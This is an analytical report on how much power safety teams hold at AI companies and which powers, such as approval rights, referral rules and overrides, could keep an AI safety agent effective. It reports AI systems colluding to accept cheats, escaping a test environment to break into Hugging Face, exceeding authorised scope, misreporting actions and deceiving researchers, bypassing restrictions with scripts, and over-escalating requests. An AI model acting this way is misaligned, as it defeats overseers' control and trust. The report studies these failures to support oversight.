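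For some agents, the best interval between memory resets may be too short to be practical. In the pairs whose histories Cahyono saved, reaching the second collusive episode took an average of about six episodes for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek and seven for Gemini. A designer who relied on resets would have to erase the agents' memories every few episodes for as long as the reward continued, and the agents would learn very little about the work. Making the rule workable avoids this problem.

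Passing on notes instead of the full memory may preserve some of the knowledge. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty team record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. But partial memory was often enough to keep collusion going in Cahyono's experiment, so a designer would have to check what the notes contain.

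Long experience doesn't always lead to drift. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, and the organisation records the reasons for every technical requirement, so new staff can learn why a limit exists as well as what their predecessors have tolerated. A safety agent's designers could keep the original limits and their reasons in a file that survives every reset, and leave out past exceptions.

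A company can also give the same case to the experienced safety agent and to a copy without its memories, which is impossible with people. A gap between their decisions would reveal drift without erasing what the experienced agent has learned. In Cahyono's experiment, after the reward stopped, new agents rejected everything while their experienced partners accepted most of the work. Someone would still have to decide which agent was right, because the experienced agents were breaking the rule but the work they accepted was usually correct.

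## How much power have safety teams at AI companies had?

Safety teams at AI companies have to deal with colleagues who train and release models. At the largest developers, safety staff mostly advise and executives decide. Still, OpenAI cancelled a major release in September 2026 because of its safety tests. Within days, news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers, who accuse it of putting corporate interests before safety.

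### A promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team had no say over releases, but the promise should have spared it from competing with product teams for computing power.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research.

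Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of the promised computing power the team received. The promise covered a share of what the company had in mid-2023, so even if fully kept, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would fall from 20% of it to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

### Who decides at OpenAI

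In the month the team ended, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee on its board to oversee major releases. OpenAI (2025) also describes a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, that evaluates risks and makes recommendations to executives.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for the most severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It then recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Executives can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a release can go ahead even if the group objects.

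Executives also appoint the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, which brings in fresh views but lets executives replace anyone who objects too often. The group's recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is a reasonable aim, but it resembles telling a safety agent to help the team meet its deadlines.

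The group has more power over which models get reviewed. It reviews every frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release, and some systems for internal use. The group also decides whether the rules cover a model when that is unclear, so a product team cannot avoid a review just by describing its model as routine.

The board can reverse the executives' decisions, and its committee can demand reports from them. But the framework does not give the advisory group a right of its own to appeal to the board. Directors who rely on executives for information could receive a favourable version, as Lehman's directors did. One safeguard is that employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so some could find out if executives overrode the group.

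A rival's behaviour can also change the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if another company had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower safeguards in response to a rival only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

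Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on some scale and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 50. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its score to 51. If the rival then drops to 30, OpenAI's minimum drops too. Unlike in the bargaining example, a company outside the negotiation could then change the default.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, makes a firmer commitment not to release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, until further measures reduce it. But it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for who decides, so the same executives presumably judge what is acceptable. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI to publish material changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days. This makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken the written rules quietly, but the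 company could still apply them more loosely.

### A warning without a number

OpenAI has described one case in which it released a model despite internal warnings. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard test results had looked good, and users in a trial had liked the new version. After the release, the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

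The testers could offer only an impression against the trial data. The release did not override the Safety Advisory Group, because the testers were not that group and the risk was not one of the catastrophic kinds it reviews. OpenAI later called the release a mistake and promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and other results looked good.

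### The pause of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's framework.

According to OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post on August 18. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

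OpenAI also changed the default for suspicious behaviour during training and testing. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The teams therefore don't have to prove that there is a danger, as NASA's engineers had to during Columbia's last flight.

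A possible weakness of the rule is that it gives three teams the duty to pause without naming one person who must act. Some later measures do not depend on anyone deciding to pause. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models offline and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop the output of research runs within 35 seconds, but someone must first give the order.

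Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Superalignment happened to be promised the same percentage, but the computing power used for monitoring grows as the models do more work. A manager who wanted it for something else would have to reduce the monitoring, not just postpone a research team's request.

OpenAI reports that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This shows that its leaders were willing to give up some output for safety after a serious incident. It is weaker evidence about the safety team's influence, because the published account leaves out whether staff had asked for these measures earlier and who opposed them.

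OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating on September 1 and described the stronger safeguards that the rating required. The company still launched the model, as GPT-6 Astra, later that month. The rating therefore changed the conditions of the release, which may be the most common way that a safety function affects a product.

### A disputed reorganisation

During the same summer, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior people in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

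In both accounts, different people were responsible for different risks. Constantin argued that no single team still saw all the risks together, although Jain might. The change could also have helped, since specialists who work alongside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner. NASA made a similar trade-off when it moved its technical authority into the engineering departments.

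In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of safety tests stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

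Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that, according to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its own actions. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

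After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to treat these problems as grounds for blocking a launch. This time the safety staff also had test results comparing the model with its predecessor, which are harder to dismiss than an impression.

Several things made this release easier to stop than another might be. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. The break-in at Hugging Face had shown what could happen when agents exceed their instructions. Customers would also dislike a model that goes beyond its task and misreports what it has done, so the product side may have had its own reasons to wait. But Gangwar notes that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI probably gave up something valuable by cancelling it.

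It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but under the framework the chief executive or a designee decides. If Jain was that designee, the head of safety had something like an approval right for this release. If executives decided, Jain's team advised them and they followed its advice.

The public accounts also don't show whether anyone argued for releasing the model. Even if nobody did, the safety staff could have had a lot of influence in Dahl's sense, because without their tests the executives might not have known about the problem and would probably have released it.

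The cancellation delayed the product line only briefly, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A short delay can still matter if the company uses it to fix the problem, but an evaluator would have to compare the two models on the same tests to find out whether it did.

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also published a paper on safety documentation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would involve safety staff before the company has spent most of the money and promised a launch date. OpenAI was still writing the rules to put this into practice.

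### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Chan's Associated Press article, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

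The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that the reason given for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

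According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals the next day.

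The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared, and Korbak says he received no further details. A company can have a legitimate reason to enforce confidentiality, especially when its models can carry out cyberattacks.

The dismissals could reduce objections whichever account is correct. The researchers fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. If the remaining staff do not know which conversation with an outside evaluator crossed the line, their safest course is to say less. In the bargaining example, this fear would make deadlock worse for the safety side. It would also lower the objection rate without any change to the formal rules. So far, the only evidence of such an effect is the account of the researchers, who have a stake in the dispute.

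### Letting outsiders in

Soon afterwards, on November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, to evaluate it from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, which followed a similar pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a separate accord with the White House.

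Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including isolated test environments, monitoring and blocking. Such controls can protect against a dangerous model without giving the safety team more power in a dispute, because executives can still decide how strict the controls should be.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

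Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which set rules for increasingly capable models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether to release a model. Before releasing one, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The officer's job was to reduce catastrophic risk, and sharing the final decision gave the role more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group had.

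But from October 2024, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had responsibilities for both safety and performance. Combining the roles might lead to better-informed decisions, but *Advocates* supports separating them.

Anthropic had also promised to pause if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' written policies.

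In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world could become more dangerous. This is a serious point, since one company's pause may do little to reduce the total risk if rivals quickly take its place.

However, the commitment could also have helped safety staff inside the company. An officer could have pointed to the promise and left others to justify breaking it. Without one, the officer has to argue each case from the beginning, against competitive pressure. It is not publicly known whether this has changed any decision at Anthropic.

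In November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger. The organisers also cited the February decision. The statement is evidence of how critics see the company's conduct, but not of how often its safety staff win arguments.

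### Google DeepMind, Meta and a comparison

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* also leave the decision to people inside the company. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. This approval right does not necessarily extend to the safety researchers who contribute to the case.

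Under Meta's 2025 rules, a leadership team considers the risk assessment and then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Specialists advise the team but cannot block its decision on their own.

The table compares the companies' written rules. It uses the 2025 versions, which some of the companies have since revised or begun to revise.

| Company | Who decides | Safety staff's right | Route to the board or outsiders | Published overrides |
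|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee | Advisory group recommends | Board can reverse decisions; outside assessors since November 2026 | None known of the advisory group; testers' doubts about GPT-4o did not stop its release |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Officer shares the final decision | Board and trust informed before release | None known |
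| Google DeepMind | Corporate governance body | Staff contribute to the safety case | May inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | None known |
| Meta | Leadership team | Specialists assess and advise | May consult outside experts | None known |

None of these arrangements lets an independent safety team make the final decision on every release. The formal differences between them may also matter less than who holds the positions. An advisory group that the chief executive trusts could change more decisions than an officer who has a vote but rarely disagrees.

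### What staff describe

Interviews with people in related jobs suggest why a formal role may not be enough to give a safety team influence. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethical concerns into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express their concerns in the metrics that companies used to reward people. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from knowledge and colleagues they relied on.

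As a result, raising a concern was often a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. This fits parts of OpenAI's history. The GPT-4o testers had no metric for their concern, and OpenAI dissolved one safety team and reorganised another within about two years. If influence depends on personal relationships, a reorganisation can reduce it even if all employees keep their jobs and titles.

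But the study predates most of the current frameworks, and its subjects worked on a broad range of ethical problems, not just catastrophic risks. Safety researchers at a frontier developer may have more status than these workers, and rival companies may be eager to hire them. Workers' accounts also cannot show how often managers were right to reject a concern.

### What outsiders cannot see

Companies settle most safety disputes in private. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. Outsiders learned of the pause only because OpenAI later disclosed it.

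Changes made before launch are even harder to detect. If a safety team persuades its colleagues to remove a dangerous feature, the public sees only the finished product. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning for major releases, but it can summarise or redact them. A model that is never released may leave no public record.

The cases that become public can give a misleading picture of a safety team's influence. Suppose a team makes ten objections. Six lead to private changes before launch, one cancels a release, and executives overrule the other three, so the team succeeds 70% of the time. Its success rate would look like 100% to outsiders who heard only about the cancellation, and like zero to those who heard only about one overruled objection from someone who resigned over it.

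All of these figures leave out objections that were never raised. A researcher who expects to lose may drop a concern before it reaches the advisory group, and the company can then truthfully report that it has never overruled the group. The new outside assessors could look for such cases if they can read early drafts and speak to staff without a manager present. Mowshowitz and OpenAI disagree partly about whether the assessors have that much access.

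## What authority would stop the erosion, and what would it cost?

Safety staff at AI companies mostly advise, as Lehman's chief risk officer did. More authority could help a safety agent keep its influence, but a power that prevents one kind of loss may not prevent another. For example, an agent with the right to approve decisions still has no say in those that never reach it. Requiring that every decision be referred to the agent would close that gap, but would not help if the agent had learned to accept everything it sees. The table lists seven candidate powers.

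| Power | Loss of influence it counters | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A safe default that settlements cannot move | Concessions that accumulate | Bargaining theory |
| Compulsory referral | A falling referral share | A study of one bank's mortgages |
| Approval or repair rights | Objections that the team ignores | The same study and experiments with AI teams |
| Access to raw evidence | Objections that never arise because information is missing | Small experiments and accident inquiries |
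| Outside control of the safety agent | Capture, or replacement by a more lenient agent | NASA's history and economic theory |
| A direct route to a person | Objections that stop at a manager | Inquiries into failed banks |
| Recorded overrides with a named owner | Breaches that nobody decided to allow | Inquiries into failed banks |

### A default that settlements cannot move

In the bargaining example, a fixed default stopped concessions from accumulating. A company can get the same effect by giving every exception an expiry date, after which the original limit applies again.

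The people who want an exception should not control the original limit. The Basel Committee sets global standards for bank regulation, and its principles in *Corporate governance* (2026) make the board responsible for overseeing risk limits. If managers decide to exceed a limit, even temporarily, the risk function should report this to the board and keep monitoring the risk.

For AI agents, the default can be built into a permission system that blocks any action without the required consent. A prompt is a weaker safeguard. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering and a survey of 80. In the survey, 80.8% rated it effective to enforce high-risk constraints outside the prompt, for example by intercepting an agent's actions, giving it as few permissions as possible or requiring a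 person's authorisation.

One interviewee described a system that started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. An agent that loses track of its instructions still cannot misuse a permission it was never given.

The survey measured what builders believe, not how often these constraints worked. Technical restrictions can also fail. In another incident in the study, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability that let it bypass a restriction on broadcasting messages.

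A fixed default can also become outdated. Some interviewees found that safeguards they had built for weaker models held back stronger ones. Stopping is not always safe either, because delaying a security update leaves a known weakness open. So the company has to choose the safe default separately for each kind of decision.

### Referral by a test that the performance side cannot edit

At the bank Berg studied, a computer system selected which loans the risk managers saw. A company can similarly use criteria to select which decisions a human team reviews, and let its risk function write those criteria. They could cover any new product or any transaction above a certain size.

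Software can check whether an AI agent's action would, for example, delete files or send data outside the company, without asking the performance agent how risky the action is. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse and having a person review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have large effects.

The test's inputs need the same protection as the test itself. Lehman's omission of part of the Archstone deal hid a breach even though no one changed the limit.

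Berg's study is good evidence that referral by rule can work, although it did not compare this with voluntary referral. A rule catches only what its author foresaw, so the safety agent should also check a random sample of the changes that the rule lets through. If it checks 50 of 1,000 such changes and finds 2 dangerous ones, the best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 are dangerous. The sample is too small for a precise figure, but it would show that the rule misses some dangerous changes.

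### Approval and repair rights

These rights have the strongest evidence behind them, from Berg's mortgage study and the experiments with a safety lead.

In a human team, an approval right can be a required signature. In a team of AI agents, the tool that releases software can require a code that only the safety agent can issue. For a repair right, the safety agent needs permission to edit other agents' files, and the others should not be able to undo its repairs without a review.

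The Basel Committee notes that a chief risk officer who helped approve a loan may find it awkward to criticise that loan later, so some banks give the officer only a veto. The choice between approval and veto matters most when the safety side has too much work, because a backlog delays decisions that need approval but lets decisions through unexamined if they go ahead unless vetoed. With AI agents, a company could keep the approval right and use a separate copy of the safety agent, with no memory of the approval, to monitor the work afterwards.

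Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for human reviewers. When the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The same rule could protect an AI reviewer. A backlog would then reduce the performance agents' output instead of making the safety agent less careful.

Performance agents may still get around an approval right. A performance agent that lacks permission for an action can ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive action, not only when a task begins.

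A repair right has a different weakness, because the safety agent then has to judge its own work. Its repairs can introduce new faults, so another agent should review them.

### Access to raw evidence

A safety agent that relies on other agents' descriptions of their work may have no reason to object even when that work is dangerous. Under the Basel principles, the chief risk officer must have access to all necessary information. An AI safety agent could have read-only access to the original logs, test results and files.

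Even original files can be misleading. Reid and colleagues describe a public 2025 experiment in which AI agents from several companies worked together to organise an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. A record of each file's creator and source would have helped a safety agent recognise the mistake.

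Support for this power is moderate. It comes mainly from the Columbia inquiry and from the simulated incident investigation, which tested an independent check of the evidence with only one model.

Some of the most useful information is not in any file, so access alone cannot provide it. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had to ask other developers why they had written code in a certain way, and pointed out that the model could not ask. Wide access also creates a privacy risk. Mireshghallah and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, even when explicitly told to protect it.

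### Control of the safety agent itself

If the performance side can rewrite the safety agent's prompt or cut its budget, the agent's other powers are not secure. Banks have a similar problem with their risk officers. Under the Basel principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the officer loses the post, the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The officer also should not hold another executive post, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer held one.

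Someone outside the performance side would control the safety agent's prompt, choice of model, computing budget, and memory resets. Any change would need a second person's approval and leave a record. Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of the rewards used to train the agents they monitor, because agents trained on those scores could learn to evade the monitors.

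These controls do not cover every change. Lyu and colleagues found that an agent's behaviour can change when its provider updates the underlying model, even if the company has edited nothing. After each update, the agent's owner could give it a fixed set of past cases and check whether it still objects to the same ones.

NASA's history suggests that financial dependence weakens a safety function, but nobody seems to have tested AI safety agents under different owners. An outside owner may also know too little about the work to write good instructions, and may face the same pressure from senior executives as everyone else.

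### A direct route to a person

A safety agent needs someone else to turn to when the manager who receives its objection is responsible for output. The Basel principles let a chief risk officer meet the board without executives present. An AI agent could have a tool that alerts a named person outside the performance side and pauses the disputed action until that person replies.

The recipient must be able to act, unlike the manager in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, which could not edit files. Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers be authorized to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions.

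The evidence that this route changes decisions is weak. None of Lehman's directors claimed they would have changed their views if they had known about the breaches. The route also depends on the recipient's attention, which an agent will soon exhaust if it reports too much.

### Overrides with a named owner

At Credit Suisse, known breaches continued without anyone clearly deciding to accept them. A company can prevent this by requiring a named executive to sign each override, with a record of the objection, the reason for proceeding and the date the permission expires. In a team of AI agents, the system would accept an override only from an identified person, never from a performance agent. If several people share an account, the record will not show who made the decision.

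A company can also use the records to review its overrides a year later and learn whether the safety agent objects too much or executives dismiss its objections too readily.

There is little direct evidence that signatures lead to better decisions. Executives may sign automatically or use an old override to excuse the next one. If they expect blame only when an override goes wrong, they may refuse to overrule a mistaken objection. The company should therefore also review refusals to override that turn out badly.

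### A fixed limit or a price on risk

Whoever holds any of these powers still needs a standard for how much risk to accept. A company can set a fixed limit, or it can put a price on risk and subtract the cost from a project's value. The table compares two invented options under each rule, with a limit of 2 units of risk and a price of 5 per unit.

| Option | Value | Risk | Value after paying for risk | Within the limit? |
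|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 18 | 3 | 3 | No |
| B, if its value rises | 24 | 3 | 9 | No |

Under the price, the company switches from A to B when B's value rises to 24, but under the limit it always chooses A.

A penalty for each unit of risk, unlike a fixed limit, allows a large enough gain in value to justify more risk. If B were a treatment that could save many lives, refusing it because of one extra unit of risk could be a serious mistake. A penalty also rewards reductions in risk below the limit. Suppose a third option has a value of 10.5 and a risk of 2. Under the limit, the company would choose it over A, doubling the risk for an extra 0.5 of value. With a penalty of 5 per unit of risk, the third option would be worth 0.5 and A would be worth 5, so the company would keep A.

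The argument for a limit is that the performance side usually estimates the value. At this price, B beats A once its estimated value exceeds 20, so a team that wants B only has to raise its estimate from 18 by just over 11%. A limit rules B out however high the estimate is. Lehman gave up this protection when it tied its limit to expected revenue, because a more optimistic forecast then allowed more risk.

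Both approaches depend on the risk estimate. To get B past the limit, the team would have to lower B's estimate from 3 to 2. With the price of 5 and B's original value of 18, an estimate just below 2.6 would be enough for B to win. The limit is harder to manipulate in this case, but an option with a true risk of 2.1 would need only a small understatement to get past it.

Economists discuss a similar choice between capping pollution and taxing it. If harm rises sharply beyond some level, a cap is usually safer, because a tax set slightly too low could allow a disaster. If harm rises gradually, a tax blocks fewer worthwhile activities. A company could therefore set a limit for catastrophic or irreversible harm and a price for ordinary risks below that limit.

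There is little evidence on how AI agents respond to the two approaches. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, some models seemed to consider a small fine worth paying. In *LCO* by Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), an agent writes its own safety constraints before a task and is stopped if every option it considers would break them. On simulated tasks, this reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0%, while its helpfulness score fell only from 7.57 to 7.28. But the experiment used older models and did not include an agent with an explicit penalty for risk.

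### What the rules require

Banking rules cover several of these powers but usually don't let the risk function block a decision. Under the Basel principles, the function should challenge decisions that create material risk, and in some cases it may direct the bank to reduce a risk. The principles are stricter about new products and major transactions, which a bank should delay until it has adequate ways to manage the risk.

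The Basel Committee (2026) published this text in February as a draft that reorganises its earlier guidance and is not intended to add new expectations. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so the principles take effect only where national regulators apply them.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted "heightened standards" in 2014. According to the OCC (2025), these set minimum standards for how large institutions govern risk and for the boards that oversee them. Under one provision, the risk function should tell the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive about a risk.

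These standards may soon apply to far fewer banks. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. The number of covered banks is expected to fall from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), although the OCC could still include a smaller bank that was highly complex or unusually risky. The change would let most large institutions choose the framework that suits them best, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026). The study of the Dodd-Frank rules found no benefit from similar requirements, which gives some support to the case for the change.

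Examiners are also changing what they look for. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts these risks with concerns about process and documentation. The new focus could spare banks a lot of paperwork, but a weakening risk function may show problems in its process, such as late reports or an empty post, before the bank loses any money.

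Companies in other industries have a different reason to give compliance staff real power. When American prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider how adequate and effective its compliance programme was. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for them to ask, including whether concerns from compliance staff have ever stopped or changed a deal. That question comes close to measuring influence in Dahl's sense. Prosecutors also ask whether a company spends much more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting risks. A company that gave its safety agent a weaker model than its performance agents might find the difference hard to justify.

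The guidance was still in use in 2026, according to Forensic Risk Alliance. But prosecutors apply it only after they suspect an offence, so it does not require a company to adopt any particular power in advance.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies similar ideas to AI developers. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign clear responsibility for the most serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable. But the code does not give safety staff a veto, so executives can still make the final decision.

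### False alarms and delay

Adding agents that look for risks can make a team too cautious. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested this with 600 scenarios based on sources such as accident investigations and emergency management records. In each scenario, a supervisor or colleague made a request, and the AI had to comply, refuse or pass the decision to a higher authority. Each request came in four wordings, three of which added pressure such as urgency.

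Eight models tried the scenarios in three arrangements. In the first, one agent decided alone. In the second, one specialist advised it on policy violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight. In the third, three specialists each covered one of these issues and could revise their advice if they disagreed. The table shows averages across the models.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Needless escalations | Share of "comply" decisions that were right |
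|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59.1% | 3.8% | 64% |
| One specialist advising | 59.9% | 15.8% | 79% |
| Three specialists advising | 55.5% | 28.3% | 84% |

The needless escalation rate is the share of requests that the agent escalated when it should have complied or refused, out of all requests it should have complied with or refused. If a company receives 100 such requests a day and each needless escalation takes a manager ten minutes, managers would lose about 38 minutes a day with one agent and 4.7 hours with three specialists.

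The extra caution also made approvals more reliable. When a team with three specialists agreed to a request, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for an agent working alone. But a single specialist achieved most of this improvement with just over half as many needless escalations. A company might therefore do better to have one safety agent consider every kind of risk than to create a separate agent for each.

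The final decision-maker sometimes gave one cautious specialist too much weight. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B did not share this bias and followed a lone recommendation to comply 80.5% of the time. For most of the models, a majority vote would have produced fewer needless escalations.

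All three specialists looked for reasons not to comply, so the results may not apply to a team that also includes performance agents. The models were older and mostly small, and each ran through the scenarios only once per arrangement. The agents also could not ask questions or suggest a safer alternative, which a real safety agent often could.

Delay can do harm even when an objection is reasonable. Reid and colleagues report that many AI agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot predict. They suggest that agents could submit individual plans for approval, or that a system could build a record of reliability, as an apprentice does. Either approach would let a company use an agent for some tasks before anyone can vouch for its behaviour on all of them.

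### Work divided to avoid review

A risk threshold gives performance agents a reason to divide their work. If the limit is 2, they can split a release with a risk of 3 into two with a risk of 1.5 each. Both get through, although the total risk is the same. A fixed penalty per unit of risk does not create this incentive, because at 5 per unit the total penalty is 15 either way.

A company that uses limits can add up the risk from related changes over a month or a whole project. But it should not treat every small release as an attempt to evade the limits, since small changes are often easier to check and reverse.

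### Performance agents that stop checking

A strong safety agent may also make the performance agents less careful. Suppose the performance agents catch 80% of their own dangerous mistakes, and the safety agent catches 80% of the rest. Then 4% of the mistakes get through. If the performance agents come to rely on the safety agent and catch only 40%, then 12% get through. If they stop checking altogether, 20% get through, the same share as if they had kept catching 80% without a safety agent.

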